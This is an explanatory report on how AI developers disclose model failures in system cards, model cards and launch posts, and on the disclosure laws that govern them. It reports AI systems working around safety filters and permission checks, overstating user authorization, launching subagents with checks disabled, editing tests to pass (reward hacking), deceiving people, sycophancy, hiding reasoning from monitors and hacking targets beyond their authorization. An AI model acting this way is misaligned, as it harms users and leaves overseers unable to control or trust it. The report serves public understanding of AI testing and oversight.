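# Which failures AI developers disclose when they launch a model, and why

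## What do AI developers publish when they launch a model, and what must they publish?

When a company releases a new AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it publishes several documents about the model. Some are advertising, while others describe how the company tested the model, how the model misbehaved in those tests, and what harm someone could do with it. For most large models, these documents are the fullest public account of how the models fail. The company writes them itself, chooses most of the tests and decides which results to publish.

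### The documents

The launch post is the announcement on the developer's own site. It is written for customers and journalists and takes a few minutes to read. Most of it covers what the new model does better than its predecessor and its competitors, with charts of test scores, prices and praise from early customers. A model card is a standard document, usually a few pages long, in which the developer states the model's purpose, outlines its training data, lists test scores and notes known limitations. Its readers are mostly programmers deciding whether to build on the model. For a model that anyone can download, the card is often the download page.

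A system card is a long public report on how a developer tested a model before release, covering risks, misbehavior and safeguards. The "system" is the model plus the filters, tools and interface around it. The developer's safety and research staff write the card for other researchers, officials, security specialists, and journalists, who will look for alarming findings. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 was about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 was about 120.

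Companies do not use these names consistently. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the software company Red Hat, found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, while Google relied mainly on model cards with separate safety documents, and Microsoft on Transparency Notes. Meta had a library of 22 system cards, but most of those are a different kind of document, which explains to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank content. The survey also found no common structure or format, which makes it hard for a buyer to compare the weaknesses that different companies admit.

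Developers publish risk reports periodically, rather than with any one launch, to argue how much danger their models pose. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's own work, and argued from several lines of evidence that this risk was very low but not zero. Research papers are written for specialists and may come out with the model or months later. For some developers the paper is the main launch document. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its paper described training methods that had not worked and R1's tendency to mix languages.

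All of these documents can change after launch day. Anthropic keeps a dated changelog in its system cards for corrected figures and added results. OpenAI tends to issue an addendum when it adds a feature or a variant of a model, and Google reissues its model cards with a new date. So two people can disagree because they are accurately quoting different versions of the same card. If a developer first discloses a failure in the third week, most of the press coverage won't include it. If a developer edits a document without a changelog, only someone who saved the earlier file can tell that it changed.

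### Where the cards came from

In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every trained model to come with a page or two that gave separate test results for different groups of people and ended with caveats. The cards would present failures as error rates, usually ones that differed between groups. In one of their examples, the card for a program that detects smiles in photographs showed that it wrongly detected smiles on older men far more often than on anyone else.

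The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 shifted the focus of disclosure from error rates to behavior, and it gave readers more information than before about how a model misbehaved. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to attack the model before release, and the card described what they got an early version to produce, including help with dangerous chemistry. It also reported a test by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, in which the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight. But OpenAI disclosed less than before about how it had made the model. In the technical report published the same day, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety.

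OpenAI had already used the name "system card" a year before GPT-4, for its image generator DALL-E 2. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalizing the idea. The rationale is that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, so a card about the model alone will miss it.

### What counts as a failure

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a model does something its developer or user does not want. For example, when a lawyer asks for precedents, the model may give a convincing citation to a case that never existed. Over a hundred such requests, it will do this in some share of its answers, so a developer can measure the failure rate.

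Launch documents describe failure modes alongside capability limits and dangerous capabilities, which can look similar. A capability limit is a task the model cannot do, such as reading the small print in a blurred photograph of a receipt. A model that replies that the picture is too blurred has not failed, but one that makes up a total has a failure mode as well as a limit. A dangerous capability is a skill that could cause serious harm if misused, such as finding unknown flaws in a home router's software. A model that finds such a flaw is working as intended, and the router's manufacturer would find the result useful. A long chapter on dangerous capabilities can therefore look like an admission of failures without describing any.

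A weakness to misuse is a gap in the safeguards. For example, a model might refuse to write a message impersonating someone's bank, then write it when the user says it is for a novel. This overlaps with a failure mode, since the developer wanted the model to keep refusing. But here the user has to set out to make the model fail, whereas the lawyer who received the invented citation did not.

Three terms from testing also recur in these documents. In a honeypot test, testers give a model a tempting chance to break a rule and record whether it does. Typically, they leave an off-limits password in a folder and make the assigned job hard to finish without it.

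Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing the intended task. Developers train models partly by having a program score their attempts, and sometimes the easiest way to get a high score is to cheat. For example, a model told to fix software until its tests pass may edit the tests instead.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. It particularly undermines the honeypot, because a model that recognizes the setup may leave the password alone for that reason, and the developer will then report better behavior than real users would see. Developers search the model's written reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

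### What developers have promised, and what the law requires

Six sets of rules affect what a developer says about its model. Governments can enforce only some of them, and the rules vary widely in how much information reaches the public.

| Rules | Binding? | Public | Only for government | Penalty for false statements | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Safety tests and significant limitations of major new models | Some sharing of risk information | None in the text | On paper |
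| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No | Safety framework; capabilities and limitations | Details too sensitive to publish | None in the text | On paper |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Basic facts; for large developers, catastrophic risk assessments | Incident reports; risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Same as California | Incident reports; disclosure statements | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
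| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act yes, Code optional | Summary of training data; under the Code, sometimes a summary of the risk report | Technical documentation; full risk report; serious incidents | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator | Yes, with fines since August 2, 2026 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | A roadmap for safety controls | Nothing specified | None | Signed; first deadlines December 31, 2026 |

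The oldest of these comes closest to requiring developers to report ordinary failures. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised at the White House to publish a report with every significant new public model. The report was to cover safety tests, effects on fairness and bias, and "significant limitations in performance" that affect which uses the model is fit for. Inventing legal citations is plainly such a limitation. The companies could hold back findings on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. They said the promise would last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and whether that has happened is debatable. The text names no one to check compliance, and some later launches came with no card.

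At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, signed a second set of promises. They repeated the pledge to report limitations publicly. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework stating which levels of risk it considered intolerable and what it would do on approaching them. A company could keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or, in its own judgment, reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. It could share those details with trusted bodies such as its home government.

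California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. They must post a transparency report before or at release. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists the required contents as contact information, release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and conditions of use. It does not list known limitations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of any outside evaluators. According to the law firm DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers can comply by including this information in a system card or model card.

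What developers must report depends largely on the definition of "catastrophic risk". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states share one definition. The text on the New York State Senate's site requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. Inventing legal citations does not qualify, even if it affects ten thousand lawyers. Most of the failures that users encounter therefore fall outside the compulsory part of the report, and developers can choose whether to describe them.

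The ban on false statements has the same limit. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own safety framework. The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, names only large developers, though it also covers a company that breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly records that the maximum was cut from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and that an exception was added for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban is harder to apply to selective disclosure, in which a company publishes some of what it knows and withholds the rest without saying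 anything false, because the omission would have to make the published part materially misleading.

Developers report much of their safety information to the state but not to the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests, and that the public will get anonymized yearly summaries from 2027. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls, but in the wording that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, this counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior",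 and only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers therefore don't have to report a model that lies in such an evaluation as an incident, and if the public learns of it, the source will usually be the developer's system card.

In the published documents, developers may also black out trade secrets and anything that touches on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires them to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and to keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was removed, but they get no such sign when a developer never wrote a finding down.

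**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The original did not require a launch report. The rewritten version does, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces that requirement to the California law. A company that satisfies California will therefore have little to add to its public documents. The two laws differ in enforcement. New York is setting up an oversight office inside its financial regulator, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million, according to BillTrack50's summary. Reports to the office are confidential, and the insurance publisher IRMI notes that private individuals cannot sue under the act.

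Both state laws face some federal opposition. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Only a court or Congress, not an executive order, can overturn a state law on federal grounds.

**The European Union.** Under the AI Act, information about a model's limitations goes to regulators and business customers. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them enough information for a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", and must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities. The only thing every developer must publish is a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models (a model is presumed to qualify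 at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold) must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one accepted way to comply. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a full report on each such model, with the test results and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The fine for misleading information applies to answers to the Commission's requests, and the provision does not mention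 what a company tells the public in a system card.

**The Accord.** On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to have internal controls on models' capabilities and behavior, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the findings. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In early December the companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*: a team, an auditor and a public roadmap for technical controls by December 31, and minimum internal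 standards by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish its work.

The Accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, an omission Desai (2026) objects to in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and so has an interest in strict qualifications, but the concern is reasonable, because a developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favorable report. A separate federal process was even less public in September. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the government reviews frontier models through a voluntary framework, which ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish.

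Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely judge from public information, including launch documents, whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Audits could in principle answer that question. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, so they argue for auditors who see the private record and publish conclusions about it. Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's board.

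## Which failures do the documents put first, and how do developers differ?

In September 2026 Google and Anthropic each released a model that writes software and works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), lists hallucination, which means stating made-up things as fact, as the first limitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 begins with whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The two models probably fail in more similar ways than these openings suggest. Much of the variation between developers arises because the companies wrote different kinds of documents for different readers, and some arises because they differ on what is worth testing.

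### Anthropic starts with catastrophic risk

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has extra filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted users. The card is more than 210 pages long, and its four-page summary begins with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards. The first finding is therefore about a dangerous capability rather than a failure. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

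A few lines later, Anthropic says it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that acts on aims its developer did not intend) as "low" instead of "very low". It attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The failures a customer might meet start on the second page of the summary. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful one-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It cooperated with misuse, and accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. When a system prompt (the standing instructions a business writes for the model) told it to say something it knew was false, it complied more often than recent models did, provided it judged the lie low-harm. When it answered factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than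 its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

On overall misaligned behavior, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, the model it replaced. Anthropic reports both comparisons and puts the unfavorable one first, though emphasizing the other would have made the model look better.

Nearly all of these admissions are comparisons without numbers. The summary's only failure rate is for overreach. While Anthropic's staff were using the model, monitoring caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it launched subagents (helper models that take on part of a job) with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic says all of this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task,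 not pursuing a goal of its own.

The 0.01% limit applies to each completion, or single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one job. If the true rate were exactly 0.01% and every completion carried the same independent chance, about 2% of jobs with 200 completions would contain a workaround. The real figure could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper bound and workarounds probably cluster in jobs where something blocks the model. But monitoring can only count the workarounds it detects, and Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

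Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, reports a clearer regression. As an agent, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work at the highest rate of the models compared, but it also "refused malicious requests at the lowest rate". Both results may reflect a single change, because a model that becomes more willing to help in general will help more honest security researchers and more attackers, even if it is no worse at telling them apart. In June, Anthropic had reported the opposite trade-off for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

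Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so customers should see fewer of these failures than the testers did. The other regressions in the summary are smaller. Opus 5.5 was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to give a harmful answer to a single message, mainly about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, but better on biological weapons. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 beat recent Claude models on nearly every measure in Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, a set of about 2,000 simulated scenarios. Depending on the test, Anthropic could truthfully describe Opus 5.5 as its best-behaved model or as the one least likely to refuse an attacker.

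Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of a long series of system card reviews, goes through the new card chapter by chapter. The chapters are in the same order as in the September card, from catastrophic risk through cybersecurity to refusals, agents and alignment. Within the alignment chapter, reward hacking during training now comes before the model's behavior in pilot use instead of after it. Unlike the new card, the September card has no separate headings for what the model does with impossible tasks or whether it will publish harmful content to public package registries, the libraries from which programmers download each other's software.

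Some of the weaknesses these cards describe in most detail are reassuring, because they limit how dangerous the model could be. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 on a research problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 said that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The Opus 5.5 card says that weaknesses like these limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce experts, which keeps it below the threshold for help with new weapons. The Fable 5.1 card lists the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers in the chapter on whether it could dangerously speed up AI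 development.

A developer has an obvious reason to report such limits in detail, since each one supports the decision to release the model, but the reports can still be accurate. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher biology threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it. The Fable 5.1 card has the same problem. A version of the model trained without refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models score so near the limit that it no longer separates them) and the targets were simulated people.

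These cards have become very long. The Claude Opus 4 card had about 120 pages in May 2025, and the Opus 4.5 card had 150 that November. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted that length with Google's brief card for Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026 the Fable 5 card had reached 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which skips parts of the card because of its length. If a specialist who reads every card starts skipping parts, few people are likely to see a failure disclosed on page 250, and the summary largely determines which failures anyone hears about.

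### Google's short cards and long reports

The Gemini 3.8 Flash card is a few pages long and refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for ten topics, from training data to acceptable use. Its two short paragraphs on known limitations begin with hallucinations. Google then writes that it is "continually working to improve jailbreak resistance", which implies a weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) but doesn't describe it. The other limitations are slow responses, heavy use of tokens (the word fragments that developers bill for), and knowledge that stops at March 2026 in some domains and January 2025 in others.

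Further down, the card gives more detail in a table of automated safety tests. Compared with 3.7 Flash, violations of Google's policies in the multilingual test rose by 5.4 percentage points, and the model refused acceptable requests 1.1 points more often. Google describes the multilingual change as slight, but readers can't check that because the table gives only differences. A rise from 1% to 6.4% would mean more than six times as many violations, while a rise from 40% to 45.4% would be modest. Google adds that staff reviewed the losses by hand and found them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or "not egregious".

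Google assessed the catastrophic risks of 3.8 Flash by relying on its tests of 3.7 Flash, which had reached none of the thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. Google found no meaningful new capabilities in 3.8 Flash in the areas the framework covers, and concluded that the new model was unlikely to reach a threshold either.

A month later came Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs past 90 pages. It covers several subjects that are missing from the Flash card:

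- whether the model recognizes tests or deliberately underperforms on them;
- how someone could lose control of the model, and how Google assessed that risk;
- specification gaming (another name for reward hacking), cheating and overreach;
- how far the model speeds up AI research, where Google found some automation of components but no significant acceleration from end to end;
- what outside testers did in biology, cybersecurity and manipulation.

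The report follows much the same order as Anthropic's cards, with misuse ahead of the model's own misbehavior. Its alignment assessment begins on page 90, the same page as in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card. No earlier heading mentions made-up facts or social bias. Someone choosing between Gemini models for customer service would learn more from the five-row table in the Flash card than from the first 90 pages on Argon.

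According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company publishes a card with essential information about each model and a detailed technical report once per model family. This saves work if the models in a family are much alike, and it spares readers a 200-page document for a minor update. But a change between two models in a family is covered only in a card, however important it is to users. Google also planned to publish its next detailed report after the 2.5 series became generally available, although people were already using the preview.

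The difference in capability between the two models justifies only some of the gap between their documents. Google recommends 3.8 Flash for "production-ready agents", but the Flash card has no test for whether the model oversteps its instructions, which an agent can do even if it isn't the most capable model in the range.

### OpenAI, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, was about 60 pages long and put ordinary failures ahead of catastrophic risks. It briefly described training, then covered disallowed content, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception. The chapter on biological and other severe risks started a little over a third of the way in and took up much of the rest.

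OpenAI gave rates for several of these failures, usually alongside a worse figure for an earlier model. It estimated that 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses in typical ChatGPT use were deceptive, for example because the model claimed to have done work it had not done, compared with 4.8% for o3, the previous reasoning model. OpenAI sometimes also gave figures when the newer model did worse. In the o3 card of April 2025, it reported that o3 made things up in 33% of answers on a test about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so more of them were right and more were wrong. Anthropic describes the same pattern in Mythos 5.1, but gives no figure in the summary.

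OpenAI's 2.1% and Anthropic's 0.01% measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-5 misbehaved 200 times as often as Anthropic's model. OpenAI counted many kinds of dishonesty in conversations with ordinary users, while Anthropic counted workarounds of safety controls in its own staff's use. Each company also built its own detector. Published rates are useful for tracking one developer over time, if it keeps the test the same, but they are nearly useless for ranking developers.

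By 2026 OpenAI's cards seemed to report less than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called that model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. A shorter card gives outsiders fewer results to check, but it isn't evidence of a worse model, or even of concealment.

xAI's cards are shorter still, at under ten pages. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared in August of that year, about six weeks after the model, and it puts abuse first: whether people could use Grok 4 to injure others, damage property or harm national security. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), abuse comes first again, followed by "concerning propensities" such as deception, and then dual-use capabilities. xAI ran those tests on a near-final version of the model, whereas Anthropic generally uses the final one.

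xAI published some unflattering numbers in those few pages. The MASK test measures how often a model under pressure says something that its answers elsewhere show it believes to be false. Grok 4 did so 43% of the time. xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and its card reported 49% for the reasoning version. The sycophancy rate had also risen, from 7% to 19%. Readers have to compare the two cards to see the regression, but the figures are clearer than a phrase like "somewhat more often".

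Meta's model card for Llama 4, from April 2025, is a single web page covering training data, energy use, test scores, and Meta's work on weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. The limitations come last and are generic. Testing could not cover every scenario, and the model may produce inaccurate or objectionable answers. In its launch post, Meta was more specific about political bias. It acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left, and reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4. Neither Anthropic nor Google gives political bias such prominence, though Anthropic tests for it. The failures a company emphasizes can depend on its critics' complaints, and conservative politicians had complained about biased chatbots for years.

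### Moonshot and DeepSeek

The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek release models that anyone can download. They report practical limitations, mainly in technical papers for other engineers. Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 lists the model's limitations in a short section. On hard reasoning problems, the model may produce so much text that its answer gets cut off. It can do worse when a user enables tools it doesn't need, and it builds complete programs less reliably from a single prompt than inside a coding tool. The report gives no rates for these failures, but elsewhere it compares how K2 and other open models resisted attempts to extract harmful content, with a success rate for each type of attack.

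DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 is similar. Besides the mixing of languages, DeepSeek reported that R1 did worse than its earlier model V3 at calling software functions, long conversations and role-play, and that giving R1 worked examples in the prompt made its answers worse. R1 also scored below V3 on a test of factual questions in Chinese, because safety training had taught it to refuse some of them. DeepSeek wrote that R1 would have scored above 70% without that training.

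DeepSeek presented that result as a loss of accuracy, and for an engineer choosing a model, it is one. An American developer might have reported it as over-refusal in a chapter on safeguards. The January paper included no tests for deception, cheating or dangerous capability. A revised version, published in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, partly filled that gap. In response to reviewers' comments, DeepSeek added material on safety and rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It also warned that anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to weaken its protections.

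Nationality is a poor explanation for the difference. Meta also releases downloadable models with brief, generic limitations, and DeepSeek disclosed more once it published where referees could ask for more. Formal promises may also play a part, since neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was among the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

### From bias and made-up facts to cheating and overreach

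The failures these documents put first have changed since 2019. In its 2019 model card for GPT-2, OpenAI warned that the model did not distinguish fact from fiction and reflected biases in its training data. OpenAI measured such biases in the 2020 GPT-3 paper and found that for 83% of the 388 occupations it tested, the model was more likely to produce a word for a man than a word for a woman. Meta tested the first Llama model for toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful text, and reported in its February 2023 paper that larger versions tended to produce more of it. The GPT-4 system card, published a month later, listed twelve areas of concern, with hallucinations first and "risky emergent behaviors", such as the model pursuing its own goals, eighth.

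Developers began measuring deception separately in 2024. That September, OpenAI searched o1-preview's written reasoning in about 100,000 test conversations and flagged roughly 0.8% of the responses as deceptive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. Google started later but moved quickly. In November 2025, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described its approach to misalignment as "exploratory", an addition to four established areas of risk. Eleven months later, the Argon report devoted at least 30 pages to loss of control.

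The documents still cover the older subjects, but give them less space. The Fable 5.1 card has about seven pages on political even-handedness, social bias and election questions combined, starting on page 70. Its alignment assessment is 49 pages long and includes the tests for cheating, deception and overreach, along with about one page on factual hallucination.

Much of this follows from what the models can now do. GPT-3 returned text to a person, who decided what to do with it. It had no files to delete and no permission checks to work around, so it could not overreach in the sense Anthropic now measures. Reward hacking has a similar history. Developers trained the early chatbots largely to imitate human writing and to give answers that human raters liked. They did not also train models at scale on tasks scored by a program until about 2024. Such training gives a model many chances to learn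 that cheating can raise its score.

The old failures have also become rarer in some respects. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version made 65% fewer factual errors than o3, and recent Claude models get close to the best possible score on parts of the standard test for social bias. A developer with limited space therefore has some reason to discuss a nearly solved problem later in the document.

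But changes in the models don't explain the whole shift. GPT-4 had already deceived a human worker about a CAPTCHA in 2023, and OpenAI reported this as a single episode because nobody then had a standard way to measure how often such things happened. Some of the later increase in reported deception comes from developers looking for it more. Models also still make up facts. Mythos 5.1 gives more wrong answers from memory than its predecessor did, and hallucination is still the first problem Google warns 3.8 Flash users about. Google also published very different lists of failures for two models released a month apart, which would not have happened if the order of failures depended only on the models.

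Company policy explains part of the rest. Anthropic and Google both begin with the risks defined in their safety frameworks, which concern catastrophes. The law now encourages the same emphasis. Anthropic lists California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice among the rules its compliance framework serves, and neither deals much with errors such as invented citations. But the law can't have started the shift, because Anthropic adopted its policy in 2023 and published the Opus 4 card before California passed SB 53.

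There is also some evidence that the old and new failures are related. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, compared how often various models cheated on agent tasks with how often they made up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that does not exist. Models that did more of one tended to do more of the other. The researchers call this weak evidence for a general tendency to bluff, and note that both behaviors could have a different common cause, such as what each developer prioritizes. When models misrepresented their work, their written reasoning often showed no plan to deceive; a typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done."

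If that interpretation is right, an agent that falsely reports finishing a job is doing much the same thing as the chatbot that invented a legal precedent. Cheating and overreach would then have become more prominent in these documents mostly because models are now given jobs to do. Reducing the coverage of made-up facts to a page or so is more of an editorial decision, and it suits the specialists who read system cards better than the lawyers and programmers who use the models.

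### The documents side by side

The xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Chinese documents in the table date from 2025, so the fairest length comparison is with Anthropic's 2025 Opus 4 card, which is about 120 pages, rather than with its much longer successors.

| Developer and document | What comes first | Regressions and failures named | Rates for failures | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 system cards, September to November 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Fable 5.1: less honest under pressure, more cooperation with misuse. Opus 5.5: lowest refusal of malicious agent requests. Fable 5.2: poor scientific judgment | One in the Fable 5.1 summary: workarounds in under 0.01% of monitored completions | Over 210 pages (Fable 5.1) |
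| Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash model card, September 2026 | Hallucinations | Multilingual safety, unjustified refusals | Changes only, such as +5.4 points | A few pages |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon report, October 2026 | Safeguards, then weapons and other misuse | Sections on specification gaming, cheating and overreach | Risks judged against capability thresholds | Over 90 pages |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 system card, August 2025 | Disallowed content | Deception and hallucination, mostly as improvements on o3 | Yes, such as 2.1% of reasoning responses deceptive | About 60 pages |
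| xAI: Grok 4 and 4.1 model cards, August and November 2025 | Abuse by users | More dishonesty and sycophancy in 4.1, visible by comparing the cards | Yes, such as 49% dishonest answers under pressure | Under 10 pages each |
| Meta: Llama 4 model card, April 2025 | Intended uses and training; limitations last | Inaccurate or objectionable answers | None for the listed limitations | One web page |
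| Moonshot: Kimi K2 technical report, July 2025 | Overlong answers that get cut off | Worse results with unneeded tools, weaker one-prompt programming | For attacks, not for the listed limitations | About 30 pages |
| DeepSeek: R1 paper, January 2025 | Weaker function calling and long conversations than V3 | Mixed languages, lost accuracy in Chinese after safety training | Test scores only | About 20 pages |

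## What happens to a failure between the system card and the launch post?

Developers usually describe the same test results more than once, at different lengths for different readers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it published a launch post for customers, a seven-point safety overview, and a system card many times longer than either. All three describe the same model, so the differences between them come from what OpenAI chose to tell each audience.

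### Astra in the launch post

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The word "aligned" makes this partly a claim about how rarely Astra misbehaves.

A few paragraphs later, OpenAI supports the claim with a honeypot test. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string of text. The testers also planted the string in nearby infrastructure that was easier to break into but which the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI built the test after earlier models went out of bounds in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

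A table near the end of the post lists six alignment results, and no other model beats Astra on any of them. Only the row on computer use includes competitors' models. On tasks OpenAI chose because they tempt a model to misbehave, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for Sol. Four rows compare Astra with Sol alone. The remaining row, for an "impossible" version of the hacking exercises, gives Astra 100% and has no score for any other model.

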